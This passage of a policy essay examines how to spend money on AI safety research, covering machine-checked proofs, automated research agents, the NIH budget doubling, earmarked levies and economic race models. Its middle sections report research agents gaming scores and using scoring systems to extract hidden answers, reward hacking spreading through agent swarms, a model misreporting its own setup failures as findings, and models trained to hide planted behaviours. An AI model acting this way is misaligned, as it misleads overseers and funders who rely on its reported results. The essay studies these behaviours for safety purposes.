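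Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to, because a small, trusted part of the proof checker Rocq tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a model's mistakes do little harm in this kind of work, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again.

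The project also needed little human effort per library. Google had already collected fuzz tests for these libraries. These tests feed code huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned each test's expected result into a statement for Claude to prove, so nobody had to work out from scratch what each library should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that human work grows with the number of programs if a person has to write a specification for each one, but stays the same if a person can write one tool that generates the specifications.

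Mathematics can work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement it proves fits on one line.

The security proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries, but only for inputs under 64 megabytes on a simulated computer, and they do not rule out other bugs. A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck becomes specifying precisely what the software should do. They work for a company that sells help with this, but they are right. For example, a sorting program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the requirement that its output be in order.

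Researchers can use compute to do a lot of security research, such as proving properties of the software that stores models or confines them to their machines. Proving that a model is honest is not yet possible, even with more compute, because nobody knows how to define honesty as a mathematical property of billions of parameters.

### Work without a reliable score

Agents do worse when nobody can grade their work automatically. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its employees' tasks and had people grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in the October round. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

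OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a safety test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake would make a model look safer than it is.

In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 a month earlier, so evidence of this kind may soon be out of date. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. The agents in the Anthropic experiments, by contrast, kept trying because they could tell from a score which attempts had failed.

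The cost of a good result can depend heavily on the cost of checking attempts. Suppose an agent produces one good result in every hundred attempts, and each attempt costs $10. If a computer can check the attempts for almost nothing, a good result costs about $1,000. If a researcher paid $150 an hour needs two hours to judge each attempt, a good result costs $31,000. Nearly all of that pays for the researcher's time, so cheaper agents would barely reduce it.

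If the researcher wrongly approves 2% of the bad results, about two bad results get through for every good one. Running more agents would produce more approved papers without improving that ratio. Using a model to judge the results instead would be cheap, but in Epoch's November tests the models rated their own output above better human work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation is most dangerous in conceptual research, because flawed human judgement lets agents' errors pass unnoticed. The paper suggests giving an agent the notes and code from the middle of a completed project, then comparing its next steps with the original team's. Another test would have non-experts and agents solve problems whose answers are known but too recent for the model to have learned. A fund could pay for such tests before paying for conceptual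 research by agents.

Auditing models for hidden flaws is easier to grade than conceptual work, because researchers can plant the flaws themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models and trained them not to confess. They had an agent investigate the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was easier to detect in models that had learned it from written documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations. A high detection rate on planted flaws is encouraging, but a flaw that arises by accident in training could be harder to find than either kind.

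Monitoring research can also use staged failures. The first-year trial in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an Apollo proposal for grants paid in stages, would spend $3 million on compute, over 160 times the cost of the weak-supervision experiment. The proposal predicts that tests of a model's tendencies will be harder to scale up, because people have to judge whether each test is realistic and valid.

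Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards questions with testable answers. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind now works on measurable tasks tied to safety problems in today's models. Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had found it difficult to explain a model's workings completely, and now wants safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

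Anthropic is spending about $29 billion on compute and infrastructure this year, so a shortage of compute probably isn't the main reason its team changed course. This is a reason not to expect a large computing grant to achieve complete explanation, though it may still be possible.

### Agents that game the score

Even when a problem can be scored, the score can mislead a funder, because agents look for any way to raise it. On the maths version of the weak-supervision problem, Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the coding version, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents also used the scoring system to work out hidden answers. The researchers had predicted none of these shortcuts, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

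Some of the shortcuts on maths and coding also raised scores on harder questions that the researchers had held back, so the usual protection against this problem failed. A funder would have seen scores on both sets of questions rise with spending and might well have paid for more, even though the agents would have learned nothing about how to supervise a stronger model. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with their own best methods.

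Chen and colleagues had stricter rules and found less cheating. One program checked each method's code before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' work afterwards. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. However, the team warns that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more score-driven agents might.

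Cheating may also spread when many agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

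In large research programmes, sharing results can spread cheating among agents, but it also makes them more productive. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents read one another's results, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, though this was a single run. A funder that wants this benefit has to accept some risk that cheating will spread, and pay for independent checks.

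Agents cannot yet do all of that checking. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test of whether research agents can find where a piece of work has gamed its metric. Current agents were not good enough at this, so for now some of the money for automated research has to pay people to build hidden tests and investigate results that look too good.

### What ten times the money buys

Suppose the agents are honest and the scores are reliable. Results will probably still grow more slowly than spending, because researchers and agents try the most promising ideas first. A simple way to describe this is

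results = k × spending^a

where k is a constant and the exponent *a* measures how well the work scales. If *a* is 1, doubling the money doubles the results. If *a* is 0.3, ten times the money gives 10^0.3, or about twice the results, and a hundred times the money gives about four times. The next dollar also buys less. After a tenfold increase in spending, an extra dollar adds only a fifth as much as it did before.

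The table applies several exponents to two cases, a tenfold increase and the addition of $3.3 billion from a 1% chip tax to the $1.9 billion that donors and governments are committing this year.

| Exponent | Results from ten times the money | Extra results from adding $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times as much | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 35% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 65% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 102% |
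| 1 | 10 times | 174% |

These exponents are assumptions. In the agent experiments, scores rise with hours of work, but each experiment covers one small problem and a narrow range of spending. The scores are also capped. Once agents have recovered 97% of the gap, more spending can recover at most the remaining 3%, so a larger grant has to fund work on a harder problem.

The exponent is probably higher for machine-checked proofs than for most other safety work, at least while there is plenty of software left to verify. Each additional library would take roughly the same amount of compute, so the number of proofs could grow almost in proportion to spending. Their value would grow more slowly if the team started with the most important libraries. For conceptual research, the exponent could be close to zero until someone finds a good way to judge the results.

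Diminishing returns on each problem strongly favor spreading money over many problems. If results grow with spending to the power of 0.3, raising the budget for one problem from $1 million to $10 million roughly doubles the results, while spending $1 million on each of ten equally promising problems multiplies them by ten. A researcher who turns a vague worry into a problem that agents can work on may therefore add more than a large increase in computing time for an existing problem. This reasoning does not hold if one problem is much more important than the others.

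A low exponent means that a government should not expect a field with ten times the money to make progress ten times as fast. But 35% more safety research could easily be worth $3.3 billion if it noticeably lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

### Spending now or waiting for cheaper AI

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, agent work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two years. A fund that waited a year could buy about 13 times as much work, which seems like a good reason to save the money.

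But diminishing returns make waiting less attractive. With an exponent of 0.3, 13 times as much agent work gives only about 2.2 times the results. Those results are also worth less if they come too late to influence the systems that they were meant to make safe. Suppose a fund has to divide its money between this year and next year, and there is a chance *p* that next year's results will still arrive in time. If the results of the two years add up, the best share to spend now is

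share spent now = 1 / (1 + (p × 13^0.3)^(1/0.7))

| Chance that next year's results arrive in time | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 25% |

A fund should spend a quarter of its money now even if its managers are certain they have time to wait, because the first dollars spent each year achieve the most. If they think there is only a 50% chance that they have time, they should spend about half.

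The formula treats all the money as payment for agents, but safety experiments also need chips for training and testing models, and the shortage has kept chips expensive. Suppose agents account for a fifth of the cost of an $18,000 experiment and chips for the rest. A 13-fold fall in the price of agents would cut the total only to about $14,700, so waiting would save 18%. More efficient training methods could save more, but human researchers would still have to judge the results, and their labor is not getting cheaper.

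The estimate also applies to a fixed level of performance. The newest models stay expensive, and safety researchers often need them, either to use as agents or to study because they are the models whose behaviour matters. Waiting is most useful when today's agents cannot do a task at any price but next year's might, which may be true of conceptual research.

AI companies get the same price cuts for their capability research. If safety funders wait for cheaper agents while developers use today's agents at full speed, the next generation of models will arrive before the safety work on it has begun. The 13-fold fall in price is therefore a reason to delay some purchases, but not the whole programme.

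Early money is best spent on things that take years to develop and will not get much cheaper, such as hidden tests, collections of well-defined problems, secure sites and people who can supervise agents. Small trials are also worth funding now because they show which kinds of work improve with more compute. A fund can put off the largest agent runs until it has a score it trusts, which it does not yet have in most areas of safety research.

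## What happened when other fields received fast money or earmarked levies

Between 1998 and 2003 the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The growth then stopped, and scientists whom universities had hired during the doubling spent the next decade competing for money that was losing value to inflation. AI safety research could face most of the same problems if a chip tax raised billions of dollars in its first year.

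### The NIH doubling

The NIH's purchasing power rose 66% between 1998 and 2003, after adjusting for the rising cost of research, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008). Before adjusting for inflation, the budget grew by about 14% a year. AI safety's headcount has been growing faster, by about 40% a year, so the speed of the NIH's increase cannot have been the whole problem.

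While its budget was doubling, the NIH funded roughly a quarter of the proposals it received, so the number of grants rose in proportion to the number of proposals. Between 2003 and 2006 it cut new awards by 20%. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals, because a laboratory without a grant may have to close. By 2007 successful applicants were writing about two proposals for every award.

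The success rate for proposals kept falling. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) reported that it had dropped from around 30% to the low teens. (The starting figure is higher than Freeman and Van Reenen's, probably because the two papers count different kinds of grant.) *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* counts people instead of proposals. About 60,000 scientists applied in the five years to 2003 and almost 90,000 in the five years to 2015, but only about 27,500 won a grant in each period. A scientist's chance of getting a grant over five years therefore fell from 46% to 31%.

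Freeman and Van Reenen explain the squeeze with a model that economists use for factories. A growing field has to hire people to expand as well as to replace those who leave, so hiring collapses when growth stops, even if the budget doesn't shrink. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5% of them a year and is growing by 40%. It hires 450 people that year and ends it with 1,400 researchers. If its budget then stays flat, it needs to hire only 70 people the next year, 84% fewer. The students who began training during the boom still haven't entered the job market.

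In medical research the burden fell mainly on postdocs, who have finished a PhD and work in someone else's laboratory while they look for a permanent job. Their numbers grew quickly during the doubling. Much of the growth came from people trained abroad, because training a PhD student takes years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that permanent faculty posts did not keep up. Over the longer run, *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools' PhD-holding faculty grew by 48% between 1993 and 2004, but the number then levelled off. More of the postdocs in the cohort it studied ended up in industry than in tenure-track research jobs. This was a reasonable outcome for drug development. In AI safety, the industry with jobs to offer is the one building the models, so a sudden funding cut could send publicly trained safety researchers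 into capability research.

Scientists winning their first major NIH grant were 42.9 years old on average in 2005, up from 37.3 in the mid-1980s. Scientists aged 35 and under received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. This trend started long before the NIH budget nearly doubled, so the extra money did not cause it, but did not reverse it either.

Universities also built too many laboratories. Harris reported for NPR that the University of Virginia doubled its biomedical laboratory space and put up two buildings for 700 more scientists and technicians. The grants did not come, and the university shed more than 300 research jobs. The labour economist Paula Stephan compared universities to shopping malls that rent space to scientists, who pay with their grants. Alberts and colleagues explain that the government had encouraged the building by letting universities include interest on construction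 debt in the overheads they charged to grants.

By 2015 inflation and flat budgets had reduced the doubling to a real gain of 14% over 1999, according to *Expansion fever and soft money plague the biomedical research enterprise*.

It is harder to say how much science the money bought. The number of American biomedical publications kept rising after 1999, but not noticeably faster than before. This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because paper counts are a poor measure of medical progress and a discovery can take decades to become a drug. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects "mixed, at best" and says annual budgets put officials under pressure to spend the money quickly. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* adds that the agency could not carry unspent money into the next year, and that the size and speed of the increase surprised the field.

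Freeman and Van Reenen argue for slower growth because the cost of expanding rises faster than the speed of expansion. A common version of this assumption is

cost of expanding = c × (researchers added in a year)²

where c is a constant. Adding 1,000 researchers in one year costs 1,000,000c, while adding 200 a year for five years costs 200,000c, a fifth as much. But the formula ignores the cost of delay. A cancer discovery that comes four years late is still worth having, whereas a method for controlling a particular generation of AI models may not be.

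The better lesson for a chip tax is to plan for when funding stops growing. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant's overheads and having universities save it to support researchers when budgets level off. Alberts and colleagues want Congress to publish a five-year spending plan and update it every year. Either would help, but a fund that can keep its own reserves would be simpler.

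### How much goes into higher pay

Public money can also fail to produce more research in the first place. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from an identity:

research spending = number of researchers × average pay

This treats people as the only input, so if the number of researchers is fixed, extra spending only raises their pay, and a laboratory that uses a grant to hire has to take people from another laboratory.

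Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested whether federal research spending raises scientists' pay, using data from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). When federal research spending rose, so did scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such gain, so it is less likely that something unrelated was raising engineers' pay.

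Goolsbee concluded that a "significant fraction" of extra spending went into higher wages, and that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. (Forbes ASAP made the stronger claim that "most of the money" went into pay.) On those figures, a safety budget of $5 billion a year would achieve what the usual estimates predict for $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion.

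The loss could be much larger in AI safety, because $5 billion is a far bigger shock to this field than defence budgets were to physics. If half of it went on pay and the rest on compute and buildings, the field's annual pay bill would rise from $440 million (1,100 people at $400,000 each) to $2.94 billion. The table shows how many people that would employ, depending on how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay.

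| Increase in researchers when pay rises by 1% | Researchers employed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | $2.7 million |
| 1% | 2,800 | $1.0 million |
| 3% | 4,600 | $640,000 |
| No limit at current pay | 7,350 | $400,000 |

The true response is unknown. It is probably near the top of the table in the first year or two, because training takes time, and should move down as students and researchers from other fields arrive. This is another reason to raise a safety budget in steps.

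Goolsbee also found that public spending makes research more expensive for companies that get no public money, so they do less of it. Later research on OECD countries and French firms, using changes in defence spending, found instead that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 4.3% more privately funded research. Much of the increase seemed to come from additional staff. The disagreement matters less for AI safety than for most fields, because many supporters of the tax would count it as a benefit if higher safety salaries made it harder for AI companies to hire capability researchers. But if those salaries made it harder for charities to hire safety researchers, the fund would just be competing for staff with organisations that share its goals.

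### The price of a new topic

A safety fund could avoid some of the training delay by persuading established scientists to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much this costs, using competitions in which the NIH set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied. If larger sums attract scientists whose earlier work is less similar to the topic, Myers could use the applications to estimate how much extra money offsets a bigger change of subject.

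*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, a shift common in the data. An earlier draft, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), said that a shift of one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that closeness to earlier work influenced scientists far more than the size of the grant did. Being in the closest 1% had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

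To find out whether winners changed their work, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more and on subjects closer to the one the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Moving 500 scientists into AI safety at $4 million each would cost $2 billion. That money would pay for research as well as the trouble of switching. The 2020 paper also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Switching probably costs less in computing, because a biologist who changes topic may need new animals and equipment, while a machine-learning researcher can study deception on much the same chips and models as before.

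The fund should still start with people whose work is already close to AI safety, such as specialists in software verification, computer security or model testing. If it offered large sums to anyone willing to call their work AI safety, most applications would come from people who planned to change their research very little.

### Paying for vaccines and captured carbon

Purchase commitments and prizes pay only for results, and donors have tried both on a large scale.

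In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. If a manufacturer supplied a vaccine that met standards set in advance, the donors would top up the price that poor countries paid for the first doses. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. Poor countries came to pay $2–3 a dose, while rich ones paid $50–100. One estimate puts the lives saved by 2020 at 700,000.

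Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives about $2,100 a life, but the commitment was not solely responsible for saving those lives. A pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries already existed when the donors made their promise, and manufacturers were developing better ones. The top-up also covered only part of the cost, with other aid and the countries themselves paying for the rest of the vaccine and its delivery. The commitment probably led manufacturers to build factories sooner and brought prices down faster. Rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, spread more slowly through poor countries, although they also had supply problems. Even if the commitment was responsible for only a tenth of the lives saved, it cost about $21,000 a life, which is still very good value.

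Elon Musk's foundation funded the $100 million XPRIZE for carbon removal, one of the largest prizes of recent years. It drew 1,300 teams from 88 countries, and participating companies raised $3.3 billion over four years. Some of that money would have arrived without the prize, because investors had other reasons to back carbon removal, including tax credits and a $925 million purchase commitment from technology companies. The 33-fold return that enthusiasts claim therefore overstates the prize's effect. The prize did find a winner that few investors would have picked, Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India.

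Both schemes depended on donors being able to specify what they wanted. For the vaccine, they could name the strains it had to protect against and the immune response it had to produce, and an outside committee could check the trial data. The carbon prize had an obvious unit, the tonne, but measuring removal was still difficult. Crushed rock absorbs carbon dioxide slowly across whole fields, so the team has to estimate the amount from soil and water samples.

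A few AI safety goals are at least as clear as a tonne of carbon. A fund could pay for each widely used program that someone proves free of a class of security flaws, or for a sealed computing site that hired attackers fail to escape from in three months. It could not write a comparable contract for a model with good intentions, because nobody can yet verify its intentions.

A clear goal also doesn't guarantee a winner. Google's prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon expired unclaimed after the teams had invested more than $420 million. Google kept the prize money, which left the teams to bear the loss. Their work had some value, since some of them later flew missions for NASA, but a small safety laboratory could not survive a loss like that.

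### Levies that piled up and levies that drifted away

An earmarked levy can raise the expected money and still fail to pay for its purpose. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, about $750 million a year. In return, the federal government promised to start collecting their used fuel by 1998. The Nuclear Waste Fund now holds more than $40 billion, and the United States still has no permanent repository for it.

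The main reason was political. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, Nevada fought the decision for decades, and the Obama administration stopped the project in 2010. A court later made the government stop charging the fee because the government no longer had a plan to justify it. The power companies sued over the broken promise and have won more than $10 billion in damages, which general taxpayers pay instead of the fund.

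The budget rules made things worse. The government collected the fees automatically, which made the federal deficit look smaller, but Congress had to vote every year to spend them. That spending counted towards the same limit as other programmes, so a dollar for the repository meant a dollar less for something else, just as it would have without the fund. Senator Warner's data-centre bill would also require a vote to release its money. A safety fund on those terms could collect chip taxes for years before any money reached researchers.

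The tobacco settlement of 1998 had the opposite problem, because states could spend the money on anything. The big cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. The agreement did not require states to spend any of it on helping smokers quit or keeping teenagers from starting, though most people assumed that a good part would go to this. Between 2000 and 2005, the states put about 3.5% of the money into tobacco control and more than a fifth into closing budget gaps. Some states sold their rights to future payments for cash.

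The agreement did name a recipient for part of the money, a national foundation it set up to discourage young people from smoking. The foundation used its share to run the "truth" advertising campaign. The same companies paid both the foundation and the states, but the foundation could spend its money only on that one purpose, while state legislatures had many other uses for theirs.

The settlement also reduced smoking because cigarette companies raised their prices to cover the payments. A chip tax might not have a similar effect. During a chip shortage, a modest tax would hardly change the number of chips in use, so nearly all of its safety benefit would have to come from how the government spent the revenue.

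### Levies that paid for their purpose

Drug-review fees worked much better. In the early 1990s, drug companies often waited two years or more for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine, because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge them for reviews. The agency hired hundreds of people, and within a decade the typical wait fell to little more than a year.

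Congress had to approve the spending of these fees each year, as it did with the nuclear waste fees, so annual votes alone cannot explain why one levy worked and the other did not. Under the 1992 law, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs. It could collect them only if the government kept up its earlier spending on reviews, adjusted for inflation, which stopped Congress from using the fees to replace existing funding. The agency also agreed to deadlines, and the law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, which the companies would have had good reason to oppose if reviews had stayed slow.

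It helped that drug companies wanted the faster reviews they were paying for, since a month's less waiting can be worth millions of dollars to the owner of a new drug. Chip buyers would get much less from safety research, and some of its findings would delay their products, so a chip-tax fund could not count on the industry to defend it. Critics have also long argued that an agency that depends on company fees and works to deadlines negotiated with the companies will approve drugs too readily. A safety institute should not negotiate its research goals with AI developers in the same way.

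The closest model for a safety fund is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares how well medical treatments work for patients. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it partly through a fee on health insurance, which began at $1 a year per insured person and is now a few dollars. The revenue goes into a trust fund that the institute can spend without a new vote each year. By law, the institute gets 80% of the fund and the health department gets the rest, mainly to spread the findings and train researchers. The institute is an independent non-profit, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, appoints most of its board.

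The institute has paid for several billion dollars of research, and in 2019 Congress renewed its funding for ten years. An earmarked fee can therefore keep a research programme going through several changes of government. That doesn't mean the research was worth the money, and critics complained early on that the institute was slow to produce findings that changed how doctors treat patients. Congress also barred the institute from using a standard measure of cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments are worth paying for. A chip-tax law could easily include a similar limit on what the research body it funds can conclude, such as a ban on recommending that a company delay a model.

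The institute's automatic funding and independent board would be worth copying in a safety fund, as would the FDA law's protection for existing budgets. If the UK passed a chip tax, a similar rule would stop the Treasury from cutting the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year and replacing it with revenue from the tax. The fund would also need permission to save money, which the NIH lacked. A later legislature could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly and could not cut off the money just by failing to vote.

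### A small field with automated labour

These cases are only a rough guide to AI safety, partly because the field is so small. Tens of thousands of scientists were already applying to the NIH before the doubling of its budget ended, so the agency could not expand much by drawing researchers from neighboring fields. AI safety has about 1,100 people and can recruit from the far larger computing profession. Over several years it could probably grow by a much greater percentage than medical research did, without raising pay as much. It also has fewer experienced people to judge proposals, so a bad decision by one large funder could misdirect a big part of the field.

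The other difference is that AI agents may do much of the work. Agents don't need years of training or lose their careers when a budget shrinks. Romer's identity still applies in a different form. Chip factories are at full capacity, so a fund that rents more chips mostly raises rental prices. People would also still have to check the agents' results, so the pay increases that Goolsbee found could go mostly to the few who can do this.

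But automation would let a fund cope with a fall in revenue better than the NIH did. Suppose a chip tax raises $3.3 billion, and the fund spends $1 billion on people and $2.3 billion on rented compute. If receipts fall by half, it can cut compute spending to $650 million and keep every researcher, even without savings. This works only if the fund rents most of its computing power. If it builds its own data centres during the boom, it could end up like the University of Virginia, with expensive buildings and no money to use them.

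## Economic models of taxing compute and subsidising safety

A chip tax would also affect how AI companies spend their own money. If compute became more expensive, developers might cut their safety work, or they might build less powerful systems that are easier to keep safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice as a race in which developers divide their compute between safety and performance.

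### The race model

Each developer buys Xp units of compute for performance and Xs units for safety, at a price of r per unit. These produce

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance work, respectively. Using 1% more compute for performance raises performance by β%, and using 1% more for safety raises safety by α%. θ measures how much harder safety gets as systems improve, so a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ%. θ could be negative for a product like a self-driving car, which nobody will buy unless it is safe.

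Safety is measured in odds. If s is 9, the odds are nine to one that the developer does not cause a disaster, which is a 90% chance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause one, so the chance that nobody does is

σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂) × …

With two developers at 90% each, σ is 81%. A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of total performance, and its payoff is

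payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

Winning is worth 1, and each developer loses d in a disaster, whoever caused it. Extra performance raises q but, if θ is positive, makes the developer's own system less safe.

Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find equilibria, meaning sets of choices where no developer could do better by changing its own choice while its rivals kept to theirs. The results were robust across the many combinations of parameters they checked, but have not been proved mathematically.

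### When dearer compute makes AI safer

With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, or equivalently, θ × β is greater than α. If a developer uses 1% more compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute raises safety by α%, but the extra performance lowers it by θ × β%. When the loss is larger than the gain, AI gets more dangerous as developers use more compute, so a tax that makes them use less reduces the risk.

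For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so θ has to exceed 1 for the tax to improve safety. Two developers, each 90% safe, respond to a very high tax by halving both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of being safe rise from 9 to 12.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 81% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 7.6 and the chance falls to 78%.

Developers would also change how they split their compute. For two identical developers, the equations imply

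Xs / Xp = (α/β) × m / (1/4 − θ × m), where m = (1/2 + d) / (1 + s)

Here m reflects the value of a little more safety, and 1/4 reflects the value of a little more performance in an even race. The price r does not appear, so a tax on all compute can change the split only by first changing s. Because m falls as s rises, developers give a smaller share of their compute to safety as they become safer. This weakens the effect of the tax but does not reverse it. When θ equals α/β, the tax changes neither the split nor the risk.

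Nobody has measured θ for the most capable models. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, which suggests that α and β may be close. But training a model to refuse harmful requests is much easier than controlling one that is more capable than its supervisors, so θ could be much higher for the risks that worry people most.

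A later model also finds that making resources scarcer can help or hurt, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. If the number of firms is below a critical level, the value of winning the race outweighs the risk it brings to each firm. Above that level, winning has negative expected value, but firms race anyway because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them too.

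The effect of extra resources on catastrophic risk reverses at this critical number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few of them. By taking resources away, a chip tax could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous and a crowded race safer. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

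*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that competition raises risk. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between the three figures are results of the model.

### When developers differ

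A government could also make compute cheaper for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can make disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, if developers lose something in a disaster (d is above zero). The rivals can then barely compete, so the favoured developer no longer has to hurry and can take extensive safety precautions. This assumes the prize is fixed. If the winner also gained from building a more powerful system or from finishing earlier, the favoured developer would still have a reason to rush.

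The government would have to create something close to a monopoly, and a smaller discount can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety falls at first as one developer's price falls, and recovers only when the discount is very large. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the danger of a small lead. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but they were playing a simplified game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies.

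Jensen and colleagues also tested which developer to subsidise when one is twice as productive at performance work and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidise the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither developer. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is worse than subsidising the laggard, because a wider gap pushes the laggard to cut corners.

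Subsidising the more careful developer is not reliably better than subsidising its rival. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer wrongly believes that safety is extremely easy, it is better to subsidise the other. When their beliefs differ less, that can be the wrong choice. If the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose. The subsidy lets that developer stay ahead while taking fewer risks, and its more careful rival will not cut much safety work to catch up.

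A government is unlikely to know θ or each company's beliefs well enough to use these results. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests that an AI company could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This could encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway.

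### A 5% tax and a 50% subsidy

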